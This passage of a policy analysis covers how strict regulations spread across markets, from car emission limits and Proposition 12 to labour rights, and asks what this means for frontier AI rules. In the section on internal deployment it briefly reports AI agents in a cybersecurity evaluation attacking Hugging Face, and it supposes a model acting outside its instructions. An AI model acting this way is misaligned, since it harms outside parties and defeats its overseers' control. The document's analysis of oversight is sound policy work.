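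Governments are also more likely to copy a strict rule if doing so helps them attract business. In a study that Vogel and Kagan summarise, the political scientist Beth Simmons found that other countries had reason to match the leading financial centres' strict capital requirements for banks, because this helped them attract capital. They had no such reason to match controls on money laundering, so the leading centres had to press for those through international bodies.

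Legislatures can also copy a rule that firms have not extended to other markets. In her interview, Bradford says that EU rules make attractive templates because they are detailed, exist in many languages and come with technical help from the EU. Inside the EU, strict product standards from Germany, the Netherlands and Denmark spread partly because the EU adopted similar common standards, which its members then had to follow. Vogel and Kagan regard this as a California effect that worked through political institutions rather than the market. Someone who looks only at the resulting laws could easily mistake such cases for market pull.

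### Whose interests the rule serves

A large market's rule may suit its own producers, who can help draft it around what they already do, while foreign firms pay more to adapt. Swire saw a significant risk that such rules would amount to trade protection and raise prices for consumers. Whether society gains overall then depends on whether the environmental or safety benefit exceeds the economic loss.

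Bradford replies that the main winners from the EU's competition cases against American technology firms are usually other American companies, not European ones, and that some of these winners had filed the complaints. But this answers the charge of protectionism only for competition law. In her earlier article, Bradford treats concern for European firms' competitiveness as a compelling explanation of why the EU wants its rules to spread, and she notes that the EU openly gave this reason for including foreign airlines in its emissions trading scheme. A rule that favours local producers can still reduce harm, but evidence of protectionism gives other countries a reason to examine the rule before copying it.

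The more basic problem is that a bad rule can spread as easily as a good one, because the firm's calculation doesn't include whether the rule protects anybody. The soap maker would extend a ban on a harmless ingredient as readily as a ban on a poison, and its customers abroad would pay for the change without having had a vote on it. Bradford says explicitly that she is describing how strict standards spread, not judging whether they are desirable. Swire reads Vogel as neutral on that question too.

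A reviewer of Bradford's book for the Cato Institute objected that the EU does not rely on weighing benefits against costs as the US does, and that the prospect of exporting its rules has encouraged it to regulate more. Bradford answers in part that the EU does assess costs and benefits, although the practice is newer and less entrenched than in the US, and that the EU is more willing to act when a risk is uncertain. The objection is weaker when a rule prevents harm that crosses borders, because people outside the strict market then receive some of the benefit as well as some of the cost.

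Countries can also copy a rule that fails to achieve its own aims. Crum reports an argument by Almada and Radu (2024) about the EU's AI Act, which aims to protect fundamental rights but relies on the methods of product safety law. If those methods are poorly suited to that aim, other countries that use the Act as a template will copy the weakness too.

The political scientist Miles Kahler, whose criticism Vogel and Kagan discuss, questions the assumption that countries with large markets prefer strict rules. He finds it plausible for environmental and consumer protection, because richer societies tend to demand more of both. But in finance and telecommunications, rich countries such as the United States may prefer weaker rules, partly because their own firms have political influence, and may spread those rules abroad instead.

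Crum questions the idea of a single rule-setter. He contrasts the Brussels effect with experimentalist governance, Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin's theory that governments facing a common problem without knowing which measures work will try different ones, watch the results and copy selectively from one another. Their rules may converge on what proves effective or remain different where circumstances vary. Crum treats the two theories as points on a spectrum and expects the AI Act to fall nearer the experimentalist end, because the risks of AI are uncertain and the Act leaves much open. He wrote in 2025, too early to measure the Act's influence. The EU negotiators' use of an American compute threshold as a benchmark fits his view.

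## Evidence from cars on whether strict rules spread

The California effect is named after California's strict limits on car emissions, which Vogel argued led other states, and then other countries, to tighten theirs. Cars suit his theory unusually well because an emission limit is a product standard and carmakers cut their costs by building the same engines in large numbers. If strict rules do not spread through trade in the car industry, they are therefore unlikely to do so elsewhere, but even if they do, other industries may behave differently.

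### Exports and emission laws

In 1970 the US Congress ordered a 90% cut in exhaust emissions from new cars, although the government postponed the limits until 1983. *Policy Diffusion of Emission Standards* (Saikawa, 2013) describes how other countries' reactions followed their export interests. Japan soon tightened its own rules and put them into effect before the United States did. In Europe, Germany and Britain, both large exporters, proposed adopting the American limits, but France, which sold few cars in the United States, vetoed the idea.

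Saikawa then tested the pattern on 129 countries from 1980 to 2000. For each year, she estimated the chance that a country without comprehensive emission limits would adopt them, given the share of its car exports that had gone to countries with limits the year before. Her estimate implies that a country sending all its car exports to such markets had about six times the odds of adopting limits as a country sending none. Each additional ten percentage points in that share was associated with odds about 20% higher. Countries adopted limits in roughly 1% of cases a year, so even the sixfold difference leaves the chance in any single year below 6%. Countries whose carmakers had few foreign markets, or small shares of them, were also more likely to adopt limits. Saikawa attributes this to firms in a weak position using cleaner technology to stand out from competitors.

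Her results also fit imitation and harmonisation. The odds of adoption rose by about 12% with each further country that had limits, and EU members, which were legally required to adopt them by 1999, were far more likely to do so. Carbon dioxide emissions from transport, her stand-in for local car pollution, did not predict adoption. The imitation result is the least secure, because the number of adopters only rises over time, and adoption also gets easier over time for other reasons, such as cheaper catalytic converters (devices that clean exhaust gas).

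Perkins and Neumayer (2010), in *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, measured how strict the rules were as well as whether they existed. They graded developing countries from 0, for anything weaker than the EU's first "Euro" standard of 1992, to 4, for the equivalent of Euro 4. A country had high export exposure if it sold many cars and parts to countries with strict limits. Among up to 147 countries in 2008, an increase of one standard deviation in exposure was associated with 90.2% higher odds of a standard one step stricter. A country with a 20% chance of reaching a given step would then have a chance of about 32%. The link with exports also held when they compared each country with itself over the years 1993 to 2008.

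Foreign investment in a country's car industry had a weaker link with strict rules. In 2008, countries with one standard deviation more investment had 44.7% higher odds of strict rules, but the link disappeared in the comparison over time. Perkins and Neumayer put little weight on the result over time because the investment data had many gaps, which they filled with zeros. The vast majority of developing countries that adopted limits copied the EU's.

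Perkins and Neumayer give two reasons why carmakers that already build cleaner cars for export often press for a law requiring them at home, rather than just selling them there. Advanced engines and catalytic converters need better fuel, which refineries mostly supply only when governments require it. Cleaner cars also cost more to make, so rivals can undercut them with dirtier ones.

China's experience fits this account. Saikawa interviewed 41 managers, researchers, officials and professors there and learned that carmakers with the technology to meet European limits had lobbied for them, while other domestic firms strongly opposed them. The government adopted the limits in 2000, once it was confident they would not hurt the industry. Strict rules also seem to attract the technology needed to meet them. Dechezleprêtre, Neumayer and Perkins (2015), in *Environmental regulation and the cross-border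 diffusion of new technology*, estimated that tightening a country's limits by one Euro step raises the inflow of foreign patents on emission control by about 14%.

The country studies by Saikawa and by Perkins and Neumayer report correlations. Both used exports from earlier years to predict later rules, which makes it less likely that the rules caused the exports. But a government that wants an export industry may raise its standards and its exports as part of one plan, and China adopted its limits partly in the hope of improving its carmakers' technology. Officials may also imitate the countries they trade with most, as Perkins and Neumayer acknowledge, which would produce the same correlation without any lobbying by exporters.

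### Japan's subsidy and American cars

There is much better evidence on whether firms change what they sell abroad. In *Global Policy Spillovers*, a working paper from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, Ito, Sallee and Smith (2026) studied a Japanese subsidy that began in 2009. Buyers received roughly $700 to $1,500, or 5 to 10% of the price of an average new car, if the model beat the fuel-economy target for its weight.

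Between 2003 and 2019, Japanese carmakers sold 94 models in both Japan and the United States and another 42 in the United States but not in Japan. The subsidy gave them a reason to improve only the first group. Ito and his co-authors therefore compared how the American fuel economy of the two groups changed. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as the price of petrol. Fuel economy in the two groups had moved in parallel before 2009. Afterwards, the models also sold in Japan improved by 8.65% more than the others. Estimates that allow for separate trends by size, body style or manufacturer range from about 7 to 11%.

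Two checks support a causal reading. American carmakers sold so few cars in Japan that the subsidy gave them little reason to redesign anything, and their models show no effect. Among Japanese models, the effect was larger for those made mainly in one location and smaller for those whose Japanese and American versions had already differed in fuel economy. So market size and the cost of making separate versions, two of Bradford's conditions, both mattered. The result still assumes that the two groups would have kept moving together without the subsidy. American fuel-economy rules also changed in this period, which is the most obvious rival explanation, but Japanese carmakers already exceeded the required standards comfortably.

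Within Japan, the same models improved by an estimated 25.2%, so about a third of the gain reached American buyers. That fraction is rough because every car in Japan could qualify for the subsidy, which left no unaffected Japanese models for comparison, and the margin of error on the 25.2% runs from about zero to more than 50%. Still, the soap maker's choice between one version and two was too simple for carmakers, who brought part of the improvement to their American models and kept some differences between the two markets.

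The cut in carbon dioxide was nonetheless larger in America than in Japan, because Americans bought more of the affected cars and drove each one about three and a half times as far in a year. Ito and colleagues calculate that the total cut was 5.4 times the cut in Japan alone, or 4.0 times in a fuller model that lets rival carmakers respond. In the fuller model, the average fuel consumption of all new American vehicles, including those the subsidy did not affect, fell by about 3.4%.

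The study tests only de facto spread, so it cannot show whether a legislature would later have adopted a similar rule. Fuel economy may also spread more easily than other improvements, since it saves drivers money on petrol and the estimates indicate that American buyers value it. A catalytic converter mainly benefits people outside the car, just as a test for whether an AI model could help someone build a weapon mainly benefits people who never use the model. A firm that applies rules requiring such measures abroad is less likely to recover the cost from its customers.

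### From car models to AI models

The Japanese study covers nine brands, including Toyota's Lexus, so the number of companies is not much larger than the number of frontier developers. Researchers could measure an effect because those companies made 136 models, many of which the subsidy did not affect. CSIS cites a count of fewer than twenty AI models above the EU's computing threshold. When a developer offers all its models in Europe, researchers also have no unaffected models for comparison. If its testing improves after a European rule takes effect, the cause could be the rule, a competitor's example or a general advance in testing methods.

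As with threats to relocate, averages are of little use when one developer's decision could settle the outcome. The findings on emission laws also don't carry over directly to AI. According to Saikawa, every country outside the EU that adopted comprehensive limits exported cars, so each had at least some firms that might gain from a matching law. Most countries and American states have no frontier developer, so if they adopt strict AI rules, domestic exporters are unlikely to be the reason. Researchers will probably learn more about the spread of AI rules from dated documents and interviews like those from China than from statistical comparisons.

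Perkins and Neumayer limit their conclusion to product standards in one industry, and they consider a race to the bottom more plausible for rules on how goods are produced. Studies of labour rights and voluntary management standards address production.

### California's permission to be stricter

Evidence that other American states follow California is weaker outside car regulation. Fredriksson and Millimet, using data on pollution control costs from 1977 to 1994, found that even California's immediate neighbours did not appear to follow it.

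Federal law gave California a special position on cars. Judge Beryl Howell set out the history in September 2026, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*. In 1967 Congress barred states from setting their own emission standards for new vehicles, because carmakers feared a patchwork of rules. It made an exception for California, which had begun regulating about a decade before the federal government. California may apply to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a waiver if it determines that its standards, taken together, protect the public at least as well as the federal ones. The EPA may refuse on only three grounds:

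1. California's determination is arbitrary.
2. The state does not need its own standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions".
3. The standards conflict with the Clean Air Act's requirements for federal vehicle rules.

The agency has granted more than 100 waivers and has refused one in full only once.

In 1977 Congress allowed other states to adopt California's standards if they copied them exactly and gave manufacturers two years' notice. By May 2025, 17 states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of them. California's air regulator estimated that states following its standards accounted for 39.7% of new cars and other light vehicles. Carmakers never face more than two sets of standards. Mondaq's *Clearing The Air* explains that they can build either "federal cars" or "California cars". Each state that joins enlarges the market for California cars without requiring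 a third version.

This arrangement complicates the original example of the California effect. A state that wants cleaner air can copy California even if none of its own carmakers ask for the change, and it does not have to write a technical standard. The federal government also took its first emission standards largely from California, and Congress required on-board emissions monitors two years after California did. Market size probably made carmakers more willing to comply, but Congress had created the legal route by which the rule spread.

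### Congress withdraws three waivers

In February 2025 the EPA reclassified three waivers as "rules", which brought them under the Congressional Review Act. The waivers covered zero-emission cars, zero-emission trucks, and nitrogen oxides from heavy-duty engines. The Act lets the Senate vote by simple majority to cancel a recent federal regulation, without the 60 votes that most legislation needs. The Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress, and the Senate's parliamentarian had concluded that waivers were not rules. Congress passed resolutions cancelling the waivers anyway, and President Trump signed them on 12 June 2025.

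California and ten other states sued the same day. At a hearing in February 2026, the judge said an earlier appeals court ruling posed "a significant challenge" to some of their claims (Atkins, 2026, *Calif. EV Waiver Fight Faces 'Significant' Hurdles, Judge Says*). He also saw "some irregularity" in how Congress had acted (Vadum, 2026, *Federal Judge Grapples With California Emissions Standards Repealed by Congress*). The latest ruling listed in the Climate Litigation Database's *California v. United States*, from July 2026, concerns only who may join the case. The repeals remain in effect while the case continues.

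That ruling let three trade groups representing carmakers or dealers join the defence of the repeals. Under Vogel's theory, firms that have already paid to meet strict rules should support them, and a trade association for zero-emission transport did ask to join California's side. But established carmakers had yet to pay much of the cost of the new standards, so they had less to protect.

In June and July 2026 the EPA sent Congress six more waivers, one dating from 2009. On 2 September Howell blocked the move for the first four and ordered the agency to treat them as waivers again. The administration has asked an appeals court to reverse her order, as Goldberg (2026) reports in *Courts Can't Nix Calif. Waiver Moves, EPA Tells DC Circ*. On 3 December the Senate voted 52–46 to revoke a separate California rule on pollution from ships in port. The House had already agreed, so the decision went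 to the president.

The resolutions Trump signed in 2025 took away California's permission to enforce three of its car standards, although its market was as large as before. The states that had copied those standards can no longer enforce them either. Bradford's conditions include a regulator's expertise and its power to punish, but a state can have both and still depend on a higher government that can withdraw its authority. Congress can also override state AI laws, whatever the size of California's market.

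Some effects may outlast the permission. The ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach have spent more than $400 million on equipment that lets ships plug in to electricity instead of running their engines. LAist's *Senate votes to revoke California rule that cuts pollution from ships* (2026) reports that, after the December vote, the director of the Los Angeles port predicted that more ships would keep plugging in there than anywhere else. He has an interest in saying so, but the equipment is already in place. Carmakers that have not yet built factories for a stricter standard have no such reason to continue.

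## Rules on products and rules on how they are made

A limit on a car's emissions is a product standard, and an inspector can check it by running the engine. A limit on smoke from the factory that built the car is a process standard, a rule on how firms make, test or guard a product, and inspecting the finished car cannot show whether the factory complied. Researchers mostly expect trade to raise product standards and lower process standards. The distinction matters for AI because much of what safety laws require of frontier developers happens inside the company.

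### Why process standards face more pressure

Suppose steel sells for 100 a tonne and costs every mill 95 to make. If one country orders its mills to fit filters that add 4 a tonne to their costs, they earn 1 a tonne while foreign mills still earn 5. Customers will not pay extra because the steel is the same. Holzinger, Knill and Sommerer (2008), in *Environmental Policy Convergence*, use the same industry to explain what follows. The mills complain of a handicap, and the government has reason to relax the filter rule, both to protect them and to attract investors. If the country instead limits an impurity in all steel sold there, and meeting the limit costs 4 a tonne, foreign mills that sell there pay it too.

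Firms also gain less from a common process standard than from a common product standard. Holzinger and Sommerer point out in *'Race to the Bottom' or 'Race to Brussels'?* that manufacturers in strict and lax countries alike may want a single product standard, because it spares them from making separate versions. A common filter rule brings no such saving, because customers everywhere already accept steel from mills with or without filters.

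The outcome also depends on whether countries may refuse imports. If they may do so on environmental grounds, Holzinger and Sommerer expect product standards to move up or down together and process standards to keep differing between countries. If every country must admit any goods that are lawful in the others, they expect both kinds of standard to fall. Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash (2009) wrote in *Trade-based Diffusion of Labor Rights* that the World Trade Organization accepts product standards as grounds for restricting imports but does not generally let countries refuse goods because of how they were made abroad. Goods made by prison labour are one exception.

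### Environmental rules rose anyway

Written environmental rules have not followed the pessimistic prediction. Holzinger and Sommerer tracked 17 numerical limits, eight of which concerned production, such as dust from large combustion plants or zinc in industrial waste water. Governments changed those eight limits 253 times between 1970 and 2005, and 229 of the changes (91%) were tightenings. For the six product limits, the share was 97%. The method inflates both figures because it counts a country's first limit as a tightening, however lax it is. Most of the loosening happened in Mexico and eastern Europe, where governments had never enforced their very strict limits and replaced them with realistic ones.

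Trade does not seem to have caused the rise in process standards. Neither a country's openness to trade nor its inflow of foreign investment predicted tighter standards. Governments tightened them more often if they had joined more international environmental agreements, or if Greenpeace had an office in the country, which the researchers used as a sign of an active environmental movement.

Holzinger, Knill and Sommerer reached a similar result by a different method. They took 40 environmental policies in the same 24 countries, most of them European, and compared all 276 pairs of countries at ten-year intervals from 1970 to 2000. They scored each pair on whether both countries had a policy, whether they used the same instrument and how close their limits were. Average similarity rose from 4% to 56%. It rose faster between countries that belonged to the EU, that joined the same international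 institutions, or that had long been members of the same bodies where officials exchange information. The amount of trade between two countries made no significant difference.

Process policies also spread as widely as product policies. By the study's figures for 2000, an average of 84% of the countries had adopted each of the 15 process policies, against 80% for each of the 11 product policies. Limits on heavy metals in industrial discharges are the clearest case. No international law required them, and the theory predicted that countries would loosen them, yet the limits became stricter and more alike. Officials learned from one another while preparing common European water policies, and Hungary copied Germany's limits.

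Process rules can therefore spread widely through agreement and imitation, even if trade does little to spread them. There are two reasons to be cautious about applying this to AI. First, both studies recorded what governments enacted, not what factories did. Second, pollution control has cost most industries little, which Vogel gives as a reason governments have rarely had to choose between competitiveness and a clean environment. An AI developer that delays a model for months while rivals release theirs may lose far more.

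Common rules may be a response to competition. Holzinger and Sommerer suggest that firms and governments seek harmonisation because it works like a cartel whose members cannot cheat. They found that national rules were usually already spreading before the EU acted, but they could not tell from their data which motive lay behind the EU's decisions. The EU had harmonised all six product limits in their study but only three of the eight process limits.

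### Labour rights and certificates

Labour rights are a harder test, because a foreign buyer has to find out what happens inside the factory. Greenhill and his co-authors studied 90 developing countries from 1986 to 2002, using a list of 37 kinds of violation of the rights to organise, bargain collectively and strike. Earlier researchers had coded these violations from official and trade union reports. The study gave each country one score for restrictions written into law and another for abuses in practice. For each country, it then averaged the scores of the countries it exported to, weighted by export volume. In 2002 Egypt's laws scored 12.5 on a scale that ran to 28.5, while the countries it exported to averaged 23.1.

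A country that sold to countries scoring one point higher on labour law had a labour law score about 0.3 points higher itself three years later. For labour practices, the figure was 0.13. This link was statistically significant only after three years, and it disappeared once the researchers allowed for changes common to all countries in a given year. Whom a country sold to mattered, but its total trade made no significant difference to either score.

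Importers might prefer to buy from countries that treat workers well, which would produce the same pattern. To check, the researchers replaced actual exports with the exports predicted by distance, economic size, shared language and similar factors, and the result for laws held.

Greenhill and colleagues argue that the gap between law and practice exists because activists and multinational companies can read a statute but cannot easily verify conditions on a factory floor. The text of a labour law therefore resembles a product standard, in that outsiders can check it, and governments under pressure can pass the law without enforcing it. The statistical link could also reflect countries weakening their laws to match customers with weak laws. The researchers think this unlikely because governments seldom rewrite labour laws to weaken them, but this is their judgement and they did not measure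 it. Average scores fell slightly over the period, so the influence of strict customers at best slowed a decline.

From 1999 to 2004 the United States let Cambodia export more textiles if it enforced its own labour laws, and monitors from the International Labour Organization oversaw compliance. Cambodia earned 80% of its export income from textiles and clothing. Studies that Greenhill and colleagues cite found that its factories largely respected workers' collective rights.

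Certificates are another way for buyers to learn about production. ISO 14001 is a voluntary international standard for how a firm manages its effects on the environment, and outside auditors certify the firms that meet it. Prakash and Potoski (2006), in *Racing to the Bottom?*, followed 108 countries over seven years and found that trade encouraged adoption where a country's main export markets had already adopted the standard. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary code, shows a similar pattern. *The Global Diffusion of Environmental Clubs*, which covers 195 countries from 1985 to 2017, reports that national industry associations were more likely to join if their country exported chemicals to countries whose associations were members, and that the total volume of chemical trade had no effect.

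Certification may spread more widely than the conduct it is meant to certify. Potoski and Prakash (2014), in *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law*, found that the effect of ISO 14001 on pollution depends on how strict a country's regulation is. Liston-Heyes and Heyes (2023), in *Is there evidence for export-led adoption of ISO 14001?*, reviewed research on whether exporting leads firms to seek certification and detected substantial publication bias, meaning that some kinds of result were more likely to be published than others. Auditors also have a conflict of interest. A study of Indian carpet makers that Greenhill and colleagues discuss found that firms hired and paid their own monitors, which gave the firms an incentive to choose lenient ones. AI developers that choose their own outside evaluators would have the same incentive.

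### Proposition 12

California's Proposition 12, passed in 2018, regulates how pigs are raised by restricting which pork can be sold. It bans the sale in the state of whole pork from breeding pigs, or their immediate offspring, if the farm confined the breeding pigs too tightly to lie down, stand up, stretch their limbs or turn around. According to The Washington Times (2023), each pregnant pig must have 24 square feet, and anyone who sells non-compliant pork risks a $1,000 fine and up to 180 days in jail. Sellers can't tell from the meat how the sow was kept, so they have to rely on information from the farm.

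The rule reaches farms that California could not otherwise regulate. The New Republic's *Neil Gorsuch’s Ruling Against the Pork Industry Contained a Telling Confession* quotes the producers' claim that Californians eat 13% of the nation's pork but raise hardly any pigs. Having almost no pig farmers who might leave made it easy for California to be strict. It also led to the producers' main complaint, that outsiders would bear nearly all the cost.

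The producers sued under the Constitution's Commerce Clause, which courts read as limiting state laws that obstruct trade between states. SCOTUSblog's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* records that in May 2023 the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to uphold the dismissal of the case. The producers had not alleged that California's law purposely discriminated against out-of-state interests, and Justice Neil Gorsuch and three colleagues also thought they had not shown a substantial burden on interstate commerce. Gorsuch wrote that producers could give their pigs the required space or reserve part of their operations for sales to California, according to the legal blog Howe on the Court.

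Chief Justice John Roberts and three other justices thought the producers had alleged a substantial burden and would have sent the case back to the lower court. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, one of the four, added that laws like Proposition 12 may raise questions under other parts of the Constitution, according to a Federalist Society summary. *Ross* therefore helps a state that wants to make the sale of an AI model depend on how the developer built it, but the majority was narrow and other constitutional challenges remain possible.

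Gorsuch's suggestion also shows why such a rule might not spread. A producer that can cheaply set aside some barns for California has no reason to rehouse the rest of its pigs. Unlike most process rules, Proposition 12 legally binds farms outside the state, but only for pork sold in California.

### What outsiders can see of AI safety

Anyone with access to an AI model can test how it responds to a dangerous request, but they cannot tell from its answers who else has a copy of its weights. The table applies the distinction between rules on products and rules on how they are made to nine safety practices. Its predictions follow from the theory and are not findings about AI.

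| Practice | Type of rule | What a buyer or foreign regulator can observe | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and other safeguards on outputs | Product | Both can test them, though not against every possible request | Rises with access to a strict market, unless developers can cheaply vary safeguards by country |
| Content marking (labels or hidden signals in AI-generated material) | Product | A regulator with a suitable detector can check outputs | Rises on the same condition |
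| Model documentation | A document that comes with the product | Both can read it, but reading does not prove it accurate | Publication spreads easily; accuracy lags |
| Pre-release testing | Process | Published results; a regulator can repeat some tests on the released model | Pressure to shorten tests, weaker where independent evaluators vouch for them |
| Security of model weights | Process | Very little unless a theft becomes public or the developer admits inspectors | Downward pressure, which the developer's own interest in guarding the weights limits |
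| Controls on internal deployment | Process | Almost nothing without access to the company | Strong downward pressure and little pull from foreign markets |
| Incident reporting | Process | The reports that developers file, but not the ones they omit | Little pressure on a cheap duty; omissions likely where no outsider notices the incident |
| Whistleblower protection | Process (employment law) | The text of the law, but seldom a case of retaliation | Little movement either way through trade, since it costs little and buyers gain nothing directly |
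| Commitments to pause | Process | The promise and perhaps a delayed release, but not whether training has stopped | Strongest downward pressure, because delay helps rivals |

Some practices fall between product rules and process rules. A regulator who repeats a test on a released model learns whether that version is dangerous, which is a fact about the product, but not whether the developer ran the test before release or changed anything in response. Documentation resembles the labour laws that Greenhill and colleagues studied, because a foreign market can demand the text far more easily than the conduct it describes.

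Self-interest protects some process standards from competitive pressure. A developer's model weights may be very expensive to build, so it would guard them without any law. But it would spend only as much as its own losses justify, even though a stolen model could also harm people who are not its customers. By the same reasoning, developers have almost no private motive to pause, unless they fear that an accident would hurt them more than the delay.

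Whistleblower protection can reveal other practices, because employees see things that a foreign regulator cannot. This protection depends mainly on the law where the employee works, so a jurisdiction with strict rules can do little to protect employees elsewhere.

The largest frontier AI developers are as easy to name as Nike, which should help process rules spread. Greenhill and colleagues speculate that consumer pressure works better when buyers can link a practice to a particular brand. Nike, for example, began auditing its suppliers after allegations of abuse in their factories. But activists could learn about Nike's suppliers from workers at hundreds of factories, while only a few employees may know about the controls inside an AI company.

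### Models that nobody has sold

Rules that begin when a developer places a model on the market do not cover what happens before then. Suppose a developer finishes training a model in January, lets its staff use it to write code and design a successor, and releases it in September. Such a rule would not apply for those eight months, and would never apply if the developer never released the model. During that time, a thief could copy the weights, or a model with access to the company's systems could act outside its instructions. Several incidents in 2026 arose in testing or training, including the July attack on the model-hosting company Hugging Face by OpenAI agents that were undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation.

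A strict market can regulate a model's period of internal use the way Proposition 12 regulates farms. That law makes the sale of pork depend on farm conditions months earlier, including those in which the pig's mother was kept. A regulator could likewise refuse a model unless the developer had tested and secured it during internal use, and had done the same for any unreleased model that helped to build it.

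This would leave two weaknesses. The penalty works only on a developer that wants to sell in that market, and it may come long after the harm. The regulator would also depend on the developer's records. Unlike a pig stall, which stays in place for years and which an inspector can measure, the limits on what a model is allowed to do can be changed by the company within minutes.

The government where an AI developer has its laboratory can send inspectors, protect employees who speak up and regulate from the first day of training, whether or not anyone ever buys the model. But it may hesitate to be strict because the developer can threaten to leave. A foreign regulator can be strict because it has no laboratory to lose, but it cannot inspect the one where the model is built. Internal deployment may therefore lack a regulator that is both able to inspect it and willing to be strict.

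The Cambodian agreement combined the two powers, because the importing country offered access to its market and the exporting country admitted monitors. A similar agreement on AI would need the consent of the country where the developers work, which for most is the United States. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates models before release, which covers part of the same period, but it does so under agreements with the developers.

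## Whether developers can keep separate versions of a model for each market

Justice Gorsuch suggested that pork producers could reserve part of their operations for California. A developer that trains one model for the whole world cannot reserve part of the training run for Europe, but it can choose which countries to sell in and vary the release date and the features around the model for each. So non-divisibility, one of Bradford's five conditions, may hold when a model is trained but not when it is released.

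### What a second version would cost at each stage

Pre-training comes first and is the hardest stage to duplicate. The developer processes enormous amounts of text and other data on thousands of chips, and this run gives the model most of its knowledge. If Europe banned some kind of training data, a developer that wanted to keep using it elsewhere would need a second dataset and a second run, and would have to carry out every later step on both models. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, call this "early forking", which means changing a fundamental feature early in development and then maintaining two sets of technology.

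A rule on the training run affects every user of the model. The same weights produce the answers in Ohio and in Lisbon, so if the developer removes training data to satisfy European regulators, users in Ohio also get a model trained without it. Rules on guarding the weights are equally hard to limit to one market, because a thief who copies the weights from one server has the whole model.

Post-training is the shorter round of training that follows pre-training, in which the developer teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. A developer could post-train the same pre-trained model in two ways, one for Europe and one for everywhere else. That would cost far less than a second pre-training run, but the developer would have to test and update both versions. Developers can often get a similar result by putting a filter in front of a single model. No company in the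 European cases described below announced a model that it had trained separately for the region.

Testing is mostly a one-off expense, so extending it to other markets costs little. If the tests reveal a problem, the developer could still fix it in only one region, for example by blocking a risky feature for European accounts. A rule that requires tests before a model goes on sale in Europe also does not stop the developer from selling it elsewhere before the tests are done.

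Developers can vary release and hosted access by market at little cost. Most people use frontier models on the developer's servers, so the developer can change features, filters and prices by account or country without changing the model's weights. It can also release a model in different products at different times. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus reached the EU 71 days late as a web app. The programming interface, through which other companies build on the model, opened there on the same day as in the United States. Developers can also choose where a model runs. Since January 2026, eligible business, education and healthcare customers have been able to have OpenAI run its models on chips in Europe, according to OpenAI's *Introducing data residency in Europe* (2025), which the company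 has since updated.

Open weights are the exception among the later stages. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them and run them on their own machines, so the developer can divide the market only by refusing a licence to people in some countries. Governments also have difficulty restricting open weights by country. Italy banned the Chinese developer DeepSeek's app within 72 hours of its launch in January 2025, but CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, notes that people could still download the weights freely.

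### Extending, splitting or withholding

The soap maker's calculation shows how these differences affect the spread of rules. In the table, c is again the cost of complying in the strict market, e is the extra cost of applying the rule everywhere, and F is the cost of a separate version. Suppose a new model would earn 100 in the EU (all the figures are invented). One possible training rule would require developers to remove a small category of data. Another would require them to remove so much that the model becomes noticeably worse for everybody. A deployment rule would require an assistant to ask for confirmation before each action it takes in another app.

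| | c | e | F | Left if it extends | Left if it splits | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild training rule | 5 | 20 | 400 | 75 | −305 | Extends |
| Severe training rule | 20 | 90 | 400 | −10 | −320 | Withholds |
| Deployment rule | 15 | 60 | 5 | 25 | 80 | Splits |

Unlike the soap maker, which could add a second production line, a developer facing a training rule will not train a separate version for one market if the second run costs more than that market is worth. It applies the rule worldwide up to some level of strictness, and withholds the model from that market if the rule is stricter.

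That level may be lower than the size of the European market suggests, because a developer can withhold one model without leaving Europe. Suppose the developer can go on selling last year's model there and still earn 80. The new model is then worth only 20 more, so even the mild training rule, which costs 25 in all, would lead the developer to withhold it. But if a rival offers Europeans a compliant new model, the old one will earn much less than 80, and the developer will have more reason to comply.

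Siegmann and Anderljung report the European Commission's estimate that its proposed AI Act would add 6 to 10% to the cost of developing a "high-risk" system, meaning AI for uses such as medical devices or hiring. A study that the Commission had ordered put the figure as high as 17%. For a system that costs €10 million to develop, compliance would add between €600,000 and €1.7 million, while building a second version from scratch could cost up to another €10 million. Much of the compliance cost is also paid only once. On these figures, a developer that sells a high-risk system in Europe would usually do better to sell the compliant version everywhere, unless customers elsewhere dislike it. The available estimates do not cover the training of frontier models, and they leave out what a developer loses if the rule makes its product slower or less capable.

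Developers can also launch elsewhere first and comply with European rules later, an option the soap maker did not consider. Suppose a model would earn 8 a month in the EU and 40 a month elsewhere, and European compliance needs two more months of work. Holding the model back everywhere would cost 96, while holding it back only in Europe would cost 16. A rule that companies must meet before selling in Europe will therefore seldom delay a launch elsewhere, even if the company eventually applies the same safeguards to everyone.

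### Two forecasts from 2022

Siegmann and Anderljung made their forecast while EU institutions were still negotiating the AI Act, when the Commission's draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models. They tentatively concluded that parts of the Act would spread both de facto and de jure. They built on Bradford's account but assessed each kind of system and each requirement separately. They thought companies were most likely to apply the rules worldwide to medical devices, some software for managing workers, some legal technology and some biometric systems. Among the requirements, they thought companies were most likely to adopt those such as risk management, record-keeping and cybersecurity worldwide. They thought worldwide adoption was less likely for products that companies already build region by region, such as credit scoring.

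They were more cautious about general-purpose models, which they called foundation models. They wrote that these models "may" also change worldwide, because a developer would want the many products built on its model to meet EU requirements by default. They foresaw that the final Act might add rules for these models, and it did.

Alex Engler expected less. In Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, published in June 2022, he argued that the answer depended on how companies build each product:

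- AI inside regulated goods such as cars and medical devices would follow EU rules widely, since manufacturers save money by running one production line. But foreign companies, governments and international standards bodies would help write the detailed standards, so the EU would not be setting the rules alone.
- AI on an interconnected platform would also tend to follow one rule. LinkedIn's system for matching jobs to candidates learns from users everywhere, and separating out the Europeans would be difficult.
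- AI that a supplier builds customer by customer, such as a tool that ranks CVs for one employer, would follow EU rules mostly in Europe. The supplier already makes many models, and code is more flexible than a conveyor belt.
- A notice that a chatbot is not human costs almost nothing, so websites would show it everywhere, though apps made for separate countries might not.

A frontier model has features of both ends of Engler's range. Its weights are as hard to divide by country as LinkedIn's network, but the assistant built on them is ordinary software that a company can change for each country.

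### What reached Europe late

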